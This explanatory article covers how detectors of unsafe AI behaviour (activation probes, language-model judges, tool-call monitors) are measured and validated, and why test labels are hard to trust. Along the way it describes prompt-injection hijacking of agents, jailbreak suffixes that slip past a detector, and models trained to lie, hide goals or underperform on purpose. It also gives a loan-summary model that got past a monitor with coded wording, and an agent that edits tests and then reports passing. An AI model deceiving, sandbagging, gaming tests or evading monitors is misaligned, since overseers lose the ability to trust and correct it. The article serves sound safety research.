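# Validating detectors of unsafe AI behaviour before they are used to act

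## What a detector does and how its performance is measured

A detector of unsafe AI behaviour scores each input, answer or agent run, and a higher score means stronger grounds for suspicion. For example, a language model may lie to its user or comply with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round the model's safety training. An agent, which is a model that calls tools such as a mail client or a command line, may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

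People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so developers use detectors to pick out the cases that need attention. Some developers now also let a detector interrupt the system's work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows a long-running model throughout its run and can pause the session and alert the user. Validating a detector means finding out, before developers let it interrupt work, how often its alarms are right and how much unsafe behaviour it misses.

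### What detectors read

Some detectors read activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. The usual kind is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from labelled examples. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues trained a probe for jailbreaks on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for deception probes, which starts from a pair of contrasting instructions and a simple dataset.

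Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that capturing one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a processing step of about 26 milliseconds. Gao argues that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so they add no information in principle for anyone who has all of that text. A probe may still extract a pattern with less data or computing power than a text classifier would need. It can also use information that a text classifier lacks when the classifier sees only part of the model's input.

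Other detectors read text, which can be the user's prompt, the model's answer, or its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers). The detector can be a classifier trained on labelled text or a second language model instructed to act as a judge. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares probes with two such judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which return a deception score and an explanation. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models a task and a solution, sometimes with the reasoning included, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the solution contained misbehaviour. A second version of the prompt also required the judge to quote its evidence. For open safety violations, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. The prompt's wording is therefore part of the detector, and a validation covers only the wording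 it used.

A third kind of detector works on the record of an agent's tool calls. Each step in the record contains the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, and its output. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can do harm only through its tools, so this record is a natural place to look. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that varied widely in complexity. The simplest was a linear classifier on ten summary features, including the length of the run and the number of different tools. The most complex was AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta. A language model receives the original request and the list of steps the agent has taken, then judges whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user.

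These kinds of detector overlap. AlignmentCheck is a language-model judge applied to tool calls, and a probe can read one model's activations while that model processes a transcript written by another.

### From score to action

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of invoices. One invoice contains an instruction to forward the folder to an outside address, and the agent prepares an e-mail that does so. The detector reads the user's request and the pending tool call and returns a score of 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.70 that the operator set in advance, so it raises an alarm.

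What happens next is the operator's choice. The main options, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. Log the alarm. Nobody's work stops, and the e-mail goes out.
2. Send the case to a human. Each alarm costs some minutes of a reviewer's time. Unless the agent waits for the verdict, the e-mail still goes out.
3. Block the action. The e-mail stays unsent and the agent has to find another way to finish the task. If the alarm was false, the user loses a legitimate step.
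4. Stop the run. All work on the task halts until someone restarts it.

Real systems combine automatic blocking with user approval. When the Claude Code classifier blocks a call, the agent first looks for an alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, The Decoder reports, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may let some risky actions through and occasionally block harmless ones. Sending every doubtful case to a person doesn't solve this, because users who have to approve each command stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

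The timing of detection matters as much as the action taken in response. Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had finished and assumed that an alert would go to an analyst. Their detection rates therefore measure the share of hijacked sessions that an analyst would find afterwards. The researchers did not estimate how many harmful actions blocking would have prevented.

There are two common ways to choose the threshold. The first fixes the false-alarm rate and lets the detection rate vary. Tehabsim and colleagues do this by setting the threshold at the score that only 5% of a set of benign prompts exceed. The second fixes the detection rate and lets the false-alarm rate vary. Abbasi and colleagues do this by setting the threshold at the score that 80% of known attacks from the training data reach. With either method, the threshold is guaranteed to meet its target only on the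 data used to set it.

### The four counts

Once there is a threshold, every case falls into one of four cells. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 agent runs, of which 50 are unsafe, so the prevalence (the share of all cases that are unsafe) is 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Safe runs | 38 (false positives) | 912 (true negatives) | 950 |
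| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Three figures follow:

- The true-positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm: 38 / 950 = 4%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 40 / 78 = 51%.

Precision has a different denominator from recall and the false-positive rate. Here the false-positive rate is 4%, but almost half of the alarms are false because safe runs outnumber unsafe ones nineteen to one. Readers often confuse the measures and take a 4% false-positive rate to mean that 96% of alarms are correct. Precision drops further as unsafe cases become rarer. Some authors report the complement of recall, which Yang and colleagues call the "miss rate" (here 10 / 50 = 20%). They call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate".

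Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is of little use here. The detector in the table scores 95.2%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

None of the three rates is enough by itself. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports results for several released guard models on recorded agent runs. Qwen3-Guard reached 100% precision on one benchmark with 10.8% recall, and ShieldGemma-27B reached 100% precision on a different benchmark with 1.0% recall. Every alarm was correct, but each model missed at least 89% of the unsafe runs. At 10.8% recall, a detector would catch about five of the 50 unsafe runs in the table. High recall isn't enough either, because a detector that flags every run has perfect recall.

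Choosing a threshold means trading missed cases against false alarms, because lowering it can only add alarms, both true and false. A similar trade-off appears between detectors. Among the 22 judges that Yang and colleagues tested, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54.

### AUROC

Much of the research literature leads with a figure that avoids the choice of threshold altogether. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. Writing S+ for the score of a random unsafe case and S− for that of a random safe one:

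AUROC = Pr(S+ > S−) + ½ Pr(S+ = S−)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. This area equals the probability just defined.

Suppose a detector scores three unsafe runs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe runs 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each unsafe run with each safe run gives nine pairs.

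- The unsafe run at 0.9 beats all three safe runs: 3 points.
- The unsafe run at 0.7 ties with one and beats two: 2.5 points.
- The unsafe run at 0.4 loses to one and beats two: 2 points.

The total is 7.5 out of 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The calculation does not use a threshold, so the AUROC is the same wherever the threshold is set. If an alarm requires a score above 0.8, the detector catches one of the three unsafe runs and raises no false alarms. If the threshold is 0.35, it catches all three but also raises a false alarm on one of the three safe runs. Halving all six scores would leave their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then never raise an alarm.

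AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main measure because the paper tests whether a model's internal states separate lies from truthful statements at all, and it leaves the trade-offs at strict thresholds to later work. But an operator has to pick a threshold, usually one that few safe cases exceed, and AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

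A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when the threshold is set for a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification; at 1% it caught 18.9%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 labelled example prompts, on jailbreaks that attach a specially built suffix to a harmful request. On the model Llama-2 the AUROC was 0.942, but MTK caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate, so MTK missed them there even though they scored higher than the great majority of benign prompts.

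### The evaluation protocol

Each of these figures depends on an evaluation protocol, which specifies which data are used for training the detector, for setting its threshold, and for testing it, and what counts as one case. Changing any of these changes what the figure measures, even if the detector's name stays the same.

MTK's performance depends on its training data, so a reported figure applies only to MTK with a particular set of example prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 1,600 example prompts with prompts shaped like the suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the eleven other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

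The data used to set a threshold matter even when the detector's scoring method stays the same. The same group set MTK's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions. When they applied that threshold to prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

Testing a detector only on the kind of misbehaviour it was trained to recognise can hide its failures on other kinds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recognise unsafe code. Its miss rate on further examples of unsafe code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate rose to 86% on programming tasks where the misbehaviour was gaming the specification.

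The last choice is what to count, such as single steps or whole tasks, and it can change a false-alarm rate several times over. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of single steps, and a safe task has ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, as Gao calculates. Steps within one task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If each alarm interrupts a user, the rate per task is the one that user experiences.

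Published protocols differ so much on these points that their results can seldom be compared. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent records. They found these through a targeted search, which they do not claim is complete. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

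Validation must answer four questions before anyone acts on a detector's alarms. Are the labels right? If not, the true-positive rate measures only agreement with the person or model that assigned them. Does the detector still perform well on data that was used neither to train it nor to set its threshold? Does it respond to the unsafe behaviour itself? A probe for deception, for example, may have learned some incidental feature of its training examples instead. Does the detector catch enough unsafe cases at a false-alarm rate that reviewers and users will tolerate?

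## Whether the test examples are labelled correctly

If the labels in a test are wrong, the detector's measured recall, false-positive rate and AUROC are wrong too, even if the testers carefully keep training and test data apart.

In a hypothetical test, a tester collects 200 answers from a model and labels the 100 false answers as lies and the 100 true ones as honest. But 30 of the false answers are mistakes, because the model didn't know the facts. A perfect lie detector flags only the 70 real lies, so the tester reports a recall of 70% and an AUROC of 0.85. A cruder detector that flags every false answer, whatever the model believed, scores higher, with a recall of 100% and an AUROC of 1. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because both halves contain mistakes labelled as lies. A probe trained on one half learns to flag mistakes, which raises its score on the other.

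Some unsafe behaviour is easy to label. If a hijacked agent e-mails a folder of invoices to an attacker, the log of its tool calls contains the e-mail. Lies are harder to label because the label also depends on what the model believed when it answered, which logs don't record.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling an example involves making a claim about the AI's beliefs and goals.

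On a practical view of belief, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This works fairly well with animals, since an observer can guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer from its actions what it believes. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot also only produces text, so if two of its statements conflict, there is no other action to show which one it believes.

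Strategic deception can be hard to tell from reflex. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet may do so only because whining has got it into the garden before. Only a poker player who bluffs is being strategic, because the player acts on what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues class a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice with the dog, since it is probably carrying out a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything.

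To tell strategic lies from habits, a researcher has to vary the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. The same kind of experiment is possible with models but takes work. Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher wording for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say that only further investigation could tell. If a test set mixes strategic lies with habits, a detector that catches every strategic lie could still score badly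 because it misses the habits.

Roleplay can also lead to fiction being labelled as deception. Models rarely deceive in their default role as an honest assistant, so researchers often put them in a fictional scene. MASK, a benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework, has a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all documents were secure, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this answer as dishonest. But the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone, much as an actor speaks false lines without trying to fool the audience.

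To check how realistic such prompts seem to models, the authors asked several Google models whether they would expect to encounter each system prompt in actual use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer. The authors concede that asking such questions may make a model notice the fiction, so the answers don't establish what the model assumed while playing the role.

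A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers commonly ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and label a contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. It did so when given convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or prompts close to a jailbreak. By contrast, a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always ended a persona from the MASK benchmark, and an instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, which would make its false answer sincere.

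Asking a model the same question in different words usually reveals what it believes, but this may fail when the model is keeping up a lie, which is when the label matters most. The researcher then has to infer the belief from other contexts, and the Qwen case suggests that beliefs may not carry over from one context to another.

### Scoring false statements instead of intent

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems. The simplest is to drop the requirement of intent to deceive and look for statements the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to obtain than strategic deception, and a detector for them might catch lies told for any reason. But labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may know the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer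 is right. It is also unclear whether something a model says while playing a role counts as a false statement.

Even if lies were labelled perfectly, a detector of false statements would miss people and models that mislead with true ones. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from a court case. A Mr Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it hid that he had had personal accounts as well.

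Berger trained truth probes, which learn to separate true from false statements, on about 6,200 statements from an existing dataset. One version read each statement alone, and another read it as the answer in a short dialogue. Berger then tested the probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. The misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats, for example, was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

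| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Single statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Single statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

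All three probes trained on single statements caught significantly more lies than misleading answers. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and also reduced false alarms. The gap reversed for Mistral, but this probably means little because that probe was right on only 61% of held-out true and false statements.

The gap matters in practice only if models can mislead this way. In a separate test with two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama for 67 and Mistral for 22. The probe figures come from ready-made answers that Berger fed through the models, so they show how probes score misleading text. A model that was itself choosing to mislead might produce different activations.

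### Labels from the chain of thought

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive the user, there is rarely doubt that the example should be labelled deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out the steps.

If testers label examples by what the model writes, they will label any deception it doesn't write down as honest. A detector that only picks up written mentions of deception will then look as good as one that detects deception in general. To test whether a detector also catches unwritten deception, testers need examples labelled some other way. This need may grow, because future models could do more of their reasoning without text, encode their written reasoning, or work out that they should leave deceptive plans out of it.

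### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also build a model organism, which is a model made to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. If they train it to conceal something, they know in advance what it is hiding. Smith and colleagues were hopeful about this approach at first but became less so during their project. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does, but it may teach only a reflex and leave the model's beliefs unchanged. Researchers can instead train the model on invented documents that present a claim as true, but the model doesn't always come to believe the claim, especially if it is implausible. With either method, they still have to check whether the model holds the belief, just as they would with any other model. If they also train it never to admit the belief, they can't use the easiest check, which is to ask it.

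One remedy that Smith and colleagues mention is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did this at the UK's AI Security Institute by training 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models assume that the user is a woman, and some that the user is a man, but both kinds deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics when the question is in English. The other four behaviours, which include inventing citations in answers about AI safety, come from an earlier collection called AuditBench.

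To train each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and collected the base model's responses under that prompt. A second model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on them without the prompt. The finished model refers to the hidden belief in its reasoning but denies it in its visible answer.

Cooney and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models held the beliefs. First, they discarded any response whose reasoning lacked a clear sign of the belief. This check isn't conclusive, because they had trained the models on written reasoning, and a model could have learned to produce such reasoning without holding the belief. So they also gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks that involve the belief without asking about it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, in which the verb form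 depends on the speaker's gender.

On these tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. An earlier model trained to assume a male user did so in 49% of cases, and one trained to assume a female user still assumed a man in 23%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the tasks can be answered well without using it. The new tasks covered six of the 13 models. For the other seven, which are AuditBench-style models, the only evidence of belief is their written reasoning.

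Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and the answer and graded its confidence that the model had lied.
- The Apollo probe, a published design trained on contrasting instructions, read activations from the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied.
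- The Unrelated Questions classifier used the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

The metric was balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive rate and the share of honest cases that raise no alarm. Random guessing scores 0.5. The comparison set consisted of ordinary questions on which a system prompt told or pressured the model to lie.

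| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.97 and 0.95 (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6) | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge's lead is partly due to how the researchers chose the examples. They kept only lies that left a trace in the reasoning, which the judge reads. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, so any verified test set can only contain lies that some method can detect. This bias probably makes the test too easy, but the probes still did badly.

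Training the lie into the model explains only some of the drops. When the researchers gave the gender instructions as a prompt to a model that had not been trained to lie, the Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier were already near chance, so they fail on this style of lying whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its poor result on the trained models seems to come from the fine-tuning. The threshold also contributes to the Apollo probe's low figure, since its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, down from 0.91.

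### Earlier results on trained liars

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to deceive or underperform. They judged that none comes with strong enough evidence to support confident claims about what a model believes. For three families, the builders had checked only that the behaviour appeared. One of these three teams said its models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming.

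Many of these models start from Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Without any hidden training, it answered yes to four of 22 questions, falsely confessing to hidden goals or similar traits. On questions about the four AuditBench traits, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models. If a researcher uses such confessions as labels, or as proof that a trained model can identify its own hidden trait, the test will include these errors.

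Factual answer keys can be wrong as well. In a setting called Harm Pressure, the tester asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, first neutrally and then with a hint of harmful intent. An answer counts as a lie if the model gets the neutral version right and the harmful one wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the Harm Pressure data in Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for lie detectors. When the tested model was Llama 3.3 70B, the reviewing model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewing model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of the source questions found a similarly high error rate.

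The labels in Anthropic's suite of dishonest models are more reliable, though some are more reliable than others. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used five settings, two with the public Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three with Claude models they had fine-tuned.

| Setting | What the model may lie about | How the researchers label a lie |
|---|---|---|
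| Harm Pressure | Answers to questions with a hint of harmful intent | Right when neutral, wrong under the hint |
| MASK | A fact in the prompt or in the model's own knowledge | A Claude judge that has the fact; a separate check without pressure |
| Password Lock | Mathematics, unless the prompt contains a password | Mostly right with the password; a judge looks for false statements without it |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it follows | A judge that has the decoded instruction |
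| Auditing game | A hidden goal from training | A judge checks whether the answer reveals the goal |

Cooney and colleagues had a model audit the Harm Pressure labels in this suite. It flagged only one label as wrong, which they disputed, and marked 15 questions as possibly ambiguous. The encrypted instruction is also a good basis for a label, because the model follows new instructions in the same code and so must be able to read them.

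Wang and colleagues express doubts about the other two trained models. The password-locked model may believe its wrong answers, or may have no stable belief about them. Their evidence against this is mixed. When they had the model write the user's next message, the imaginary user admitted an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. They also point out that the model can classify its own quoted solutions as true or false with an AUROC of 0.87, but this is the same technique they evaluate as a lie detector, so it can't independently support the labels. For the auditing game, they say they don't know the highest attainable score, because it is unclear how well the model knows its own goal. Cooney and colleagues nevertheless count the evidence for that goal among the strongest in the literature, because the model also exploited biases it had not been trained on.

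Across the five settings, asking the model to classify its statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which first fine-tuned the model for honesty, gave 0.88. These averages mix settings in which a lie is fairly certain with others where there may be no belief to detect. A low score on the auditing game could mean that the detector failed or that the labels are wrong, so the results for each setting are more informative than the average.

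The probes also failed on the verified models, which were trained to lie and for which there is better evidence of what they believe. Incorrect labels therefore can't fully explain the detectors' earlier poor results. The test is still narrow, because it used two closely related base models and the training method may leave the models behaving much as if they had been given a prompt.

### Cases in the wild and the hope of generalisation

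Instead of staging lies, researchers could collect misbehaviour from agents doing real tasks. For example, an agent might edit a test file and then report that its code passes, so that its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this work, but they expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label as staged ones because there are more possible explanations for the behaviour. The agent may have learned in training that editing tests earns reward, without intending to deceive anyone.

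The model's motive may not matter for a runtime decision. An operator who wants to block edits to test files can label the edits without judging why the model made them. But the labelling rule still needs checking. For example, a tester might set coding tasks that are meant to be impossible and label every pass as cheating. If one task has an honest solution after all, passes that use it will be mislabelled.

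The last of the five ways is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether it will, though they don't claim that it won't. They argue that developers need evidence before they do something as costly as pausing a deployment because of a detector's output. The drop in detection performance from prompted to trained lies in the 2026 experiment is a reason for caution, although neither kind is known to resemble the strategic lies of a more capable model.

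### Labels fixed by intervention

Another approach is to manipulate the cause of a model's answer instead of trying to determine what the model believes. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) presents a set of tests for detectors that read a model's chain of thought. In the intervention tests, the researcher runs a prompt with and without a small change, such as a hint that the answer is B. If B becomes much more common with the hint, the hint influenced the model, and the detector should find signs of this in the reasoning.

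Comparing a model's responses with and without a hint gives a reliable label for the prompt but not for each response. Suppose the model answers B in 20 of 100 responses without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. If the hint never turns the model away from B, it caused about 50 of the 70 B answers. The other 20 would have been B anyway, but we can't tell which ones they are. Now suppose the detector flags 50 of the 70. If these are exactly the 50 that the hint caused, recall is 100%. If they include all 20 of the others, the detector has caught only 30 of the 50, so recall is 60%. The true recall is between 60% and 100%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind for recall on the cases that an intervention caused.

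Chance can also make a hint look stronger than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the OpenAI tests to a language model called Beam. To guard against chance effects, the developers draw 30 responses for each version of a prompt, use some to select the prompts on which the intervention works, and score the detector only on the remaining responses. If they used the same responses for both steps, they would tend to select prompts where luck had exaggerated the effect.

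The OpenAI set contains two other kinds of test. In process tests, every route to the right answer passes through known steps, so a correct answer shows that the model took one of those routes. In outcome-property tests, the output itself determines the label, such as whether an action was harmful. These come closest to what an operator wants to detect, but they need a model that misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model under test never misbehaved on the one public dataset of this kind, which left no unsafe cases to score. Intervention tests avoid this shortage, but they measure only whether a detector can detect an influence. Following a hint is often harmless, so a good score doesn't show that the same detector would detect an attack or a lie.

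### Validation without labels

Sometimes there are no trustworthy labels. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose the safest of several language models without a Norwegian safety benchmark. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has one model question the candidate and another grade the conversation. They require the scores to meet three conditions instead of agreeing with labels.

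The scores must reflect a known difference between models. SimpleAudit separated ordinary models from versions of the same size with their refusals removed, with AUROC values between 0.89 and 1.00 when it used its more reliable questioners and graders. The model being tested must also account for more of the variation in scores than the questioner or the grader does. On a measure of explained variation, the values were 0.52 for the model, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the grader. The scores must also be stable. A single run on an ordinary model typically differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, whereas an average of nine runs was within about one point.

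The choice of grader still matters. The smallest one passed, or rated as less serious, 44% of the cases that a much stronger model rated as severe. Meeting the three requirements shows that the scores depend on the model under test and not mainly on noise or the measuring apparatus. Gautam and colleagues say this does not prove that the scores reflect safety in real use.

SimpleAudit compares whole models, but a tester could apply similar requirements to a detector. Its scores should differ between a model that refuses and one that does not, and they should barely change on a rerun or when the judge's prompt is paraphrased. If the detector fails either requirement, the tester has found a problem without needing labels. Passing is weaker evidence, because a detector that merely counts apologetic refusals would separate the two models just as well.

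## Held-out examples from the same source

Even with correct labels, a tester can judge a detector fairly only on cases the detector has not learned from. Testers usually get these cases from a random split, in which they shuffle one dataset, train the detector on most of the rows and test it on the rest.

A detector's score on its training rows means little, because a large detector can memorise them. Each layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 activations per token, and a linear probe on that many numbers can perfectly separate almost any set of 3,585 examples, even if the labels are random. On held-out rows with random labels, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 0.5. If a probe does clearly better than that on held-out rows, it has learned a pattern in the dataset that links activations to labels, rather than just memorising its training rows.

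Held-out examples also show whether a threshold still catches as much as it did in training. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds to catch 80% of training attacks, then tested three detectors on held-out agent runs from the same benchmark. A logistic regression on ten summary features caught 79.5% of the held-out attacks, and one that also counted the calls to each tool caught 77.1%. A neural network that reads the tool calls in order had the highest AUROC of the three but caught only 68.2%, probably because it had fitted the training attacks more closely.

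The test score from a random split predicts a detector's performance in use only if new cases will resemble the training data as closely as the test rows do. Datasets often contain groups of related rows, such as several answers to one question or several runs of one task. Shuffling the rows puts members of the same group in both the training and test sets, whereas the cases an operator encounters may mostly come from new groups.

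### A detector that only recognises questions

Suppose a tester has 100 questions and a model's ten answers to each. Half the questions are hard, and nine of the ten answers to each are wrong. The other half are easy, and one of the ten answers to each is wrong. The tester shuffles all 1,000 answers and trains a detector on 75% of them.

An imaginary detector ignores the answers completely. It looks up the question and gives a score of 1 if most of the training answers to that question were wrong, and 0 if most were right. To find its AUROC, we compare a random wrong answer with a random right one:

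| Wrong answer belongs to | Right answer belongs to | Share of pairs | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard question | An easy question | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 1 |
| A hard question | A hard question | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | ½ |
| An easy question | An easy question | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | ½ |
| An easy question | A hard question | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0 |

The AUROC is about 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If the tester asks new questions instead, the detector has nothing to look up, so it gives every answer the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. A grouped split, which keeps all ten answers to a question on the same side, would have shown this failure.

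In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) measured how the way data is split affects real detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They generated ten answers per question with two language models on four question-answering datasets. They then trained three detectors that read activations, once with the data split by answer and once with it split by question, keeping everything else the same.

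When 75% of the answers go into training, a question with ten answers has some in both the training and held-out sets with probability 1 − 0.75^10 − 0.25^10, or 94.4%. The observed overlap on two of the datasets was 92.6% to 95.7%. Splitting by answer raised the AUROC for every combination of detector, model and dataset, by 0.8 to 13.3 points (hundredths of AUROC). The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets.

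| Detector | NQ-Open, by answer | NQ-Open, by question | TyDiQA-GP, by answer | TyDiQA-GP, by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.918 | 0.799 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| LOTUS | 0.911 | 0.793 | 0.947 | 0.879 |

Having the same questions in the training and test sets helps some detectors more than others, so it can change which one looks best. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP beats ACT-ViT when the data is split by answer but loses to it when the data is split by question. On NQ-Open, the researchers' own method, LOTUS, leads ACT-ViT by eight points when the data is split by answer but by only 0.2 when it is split by question.

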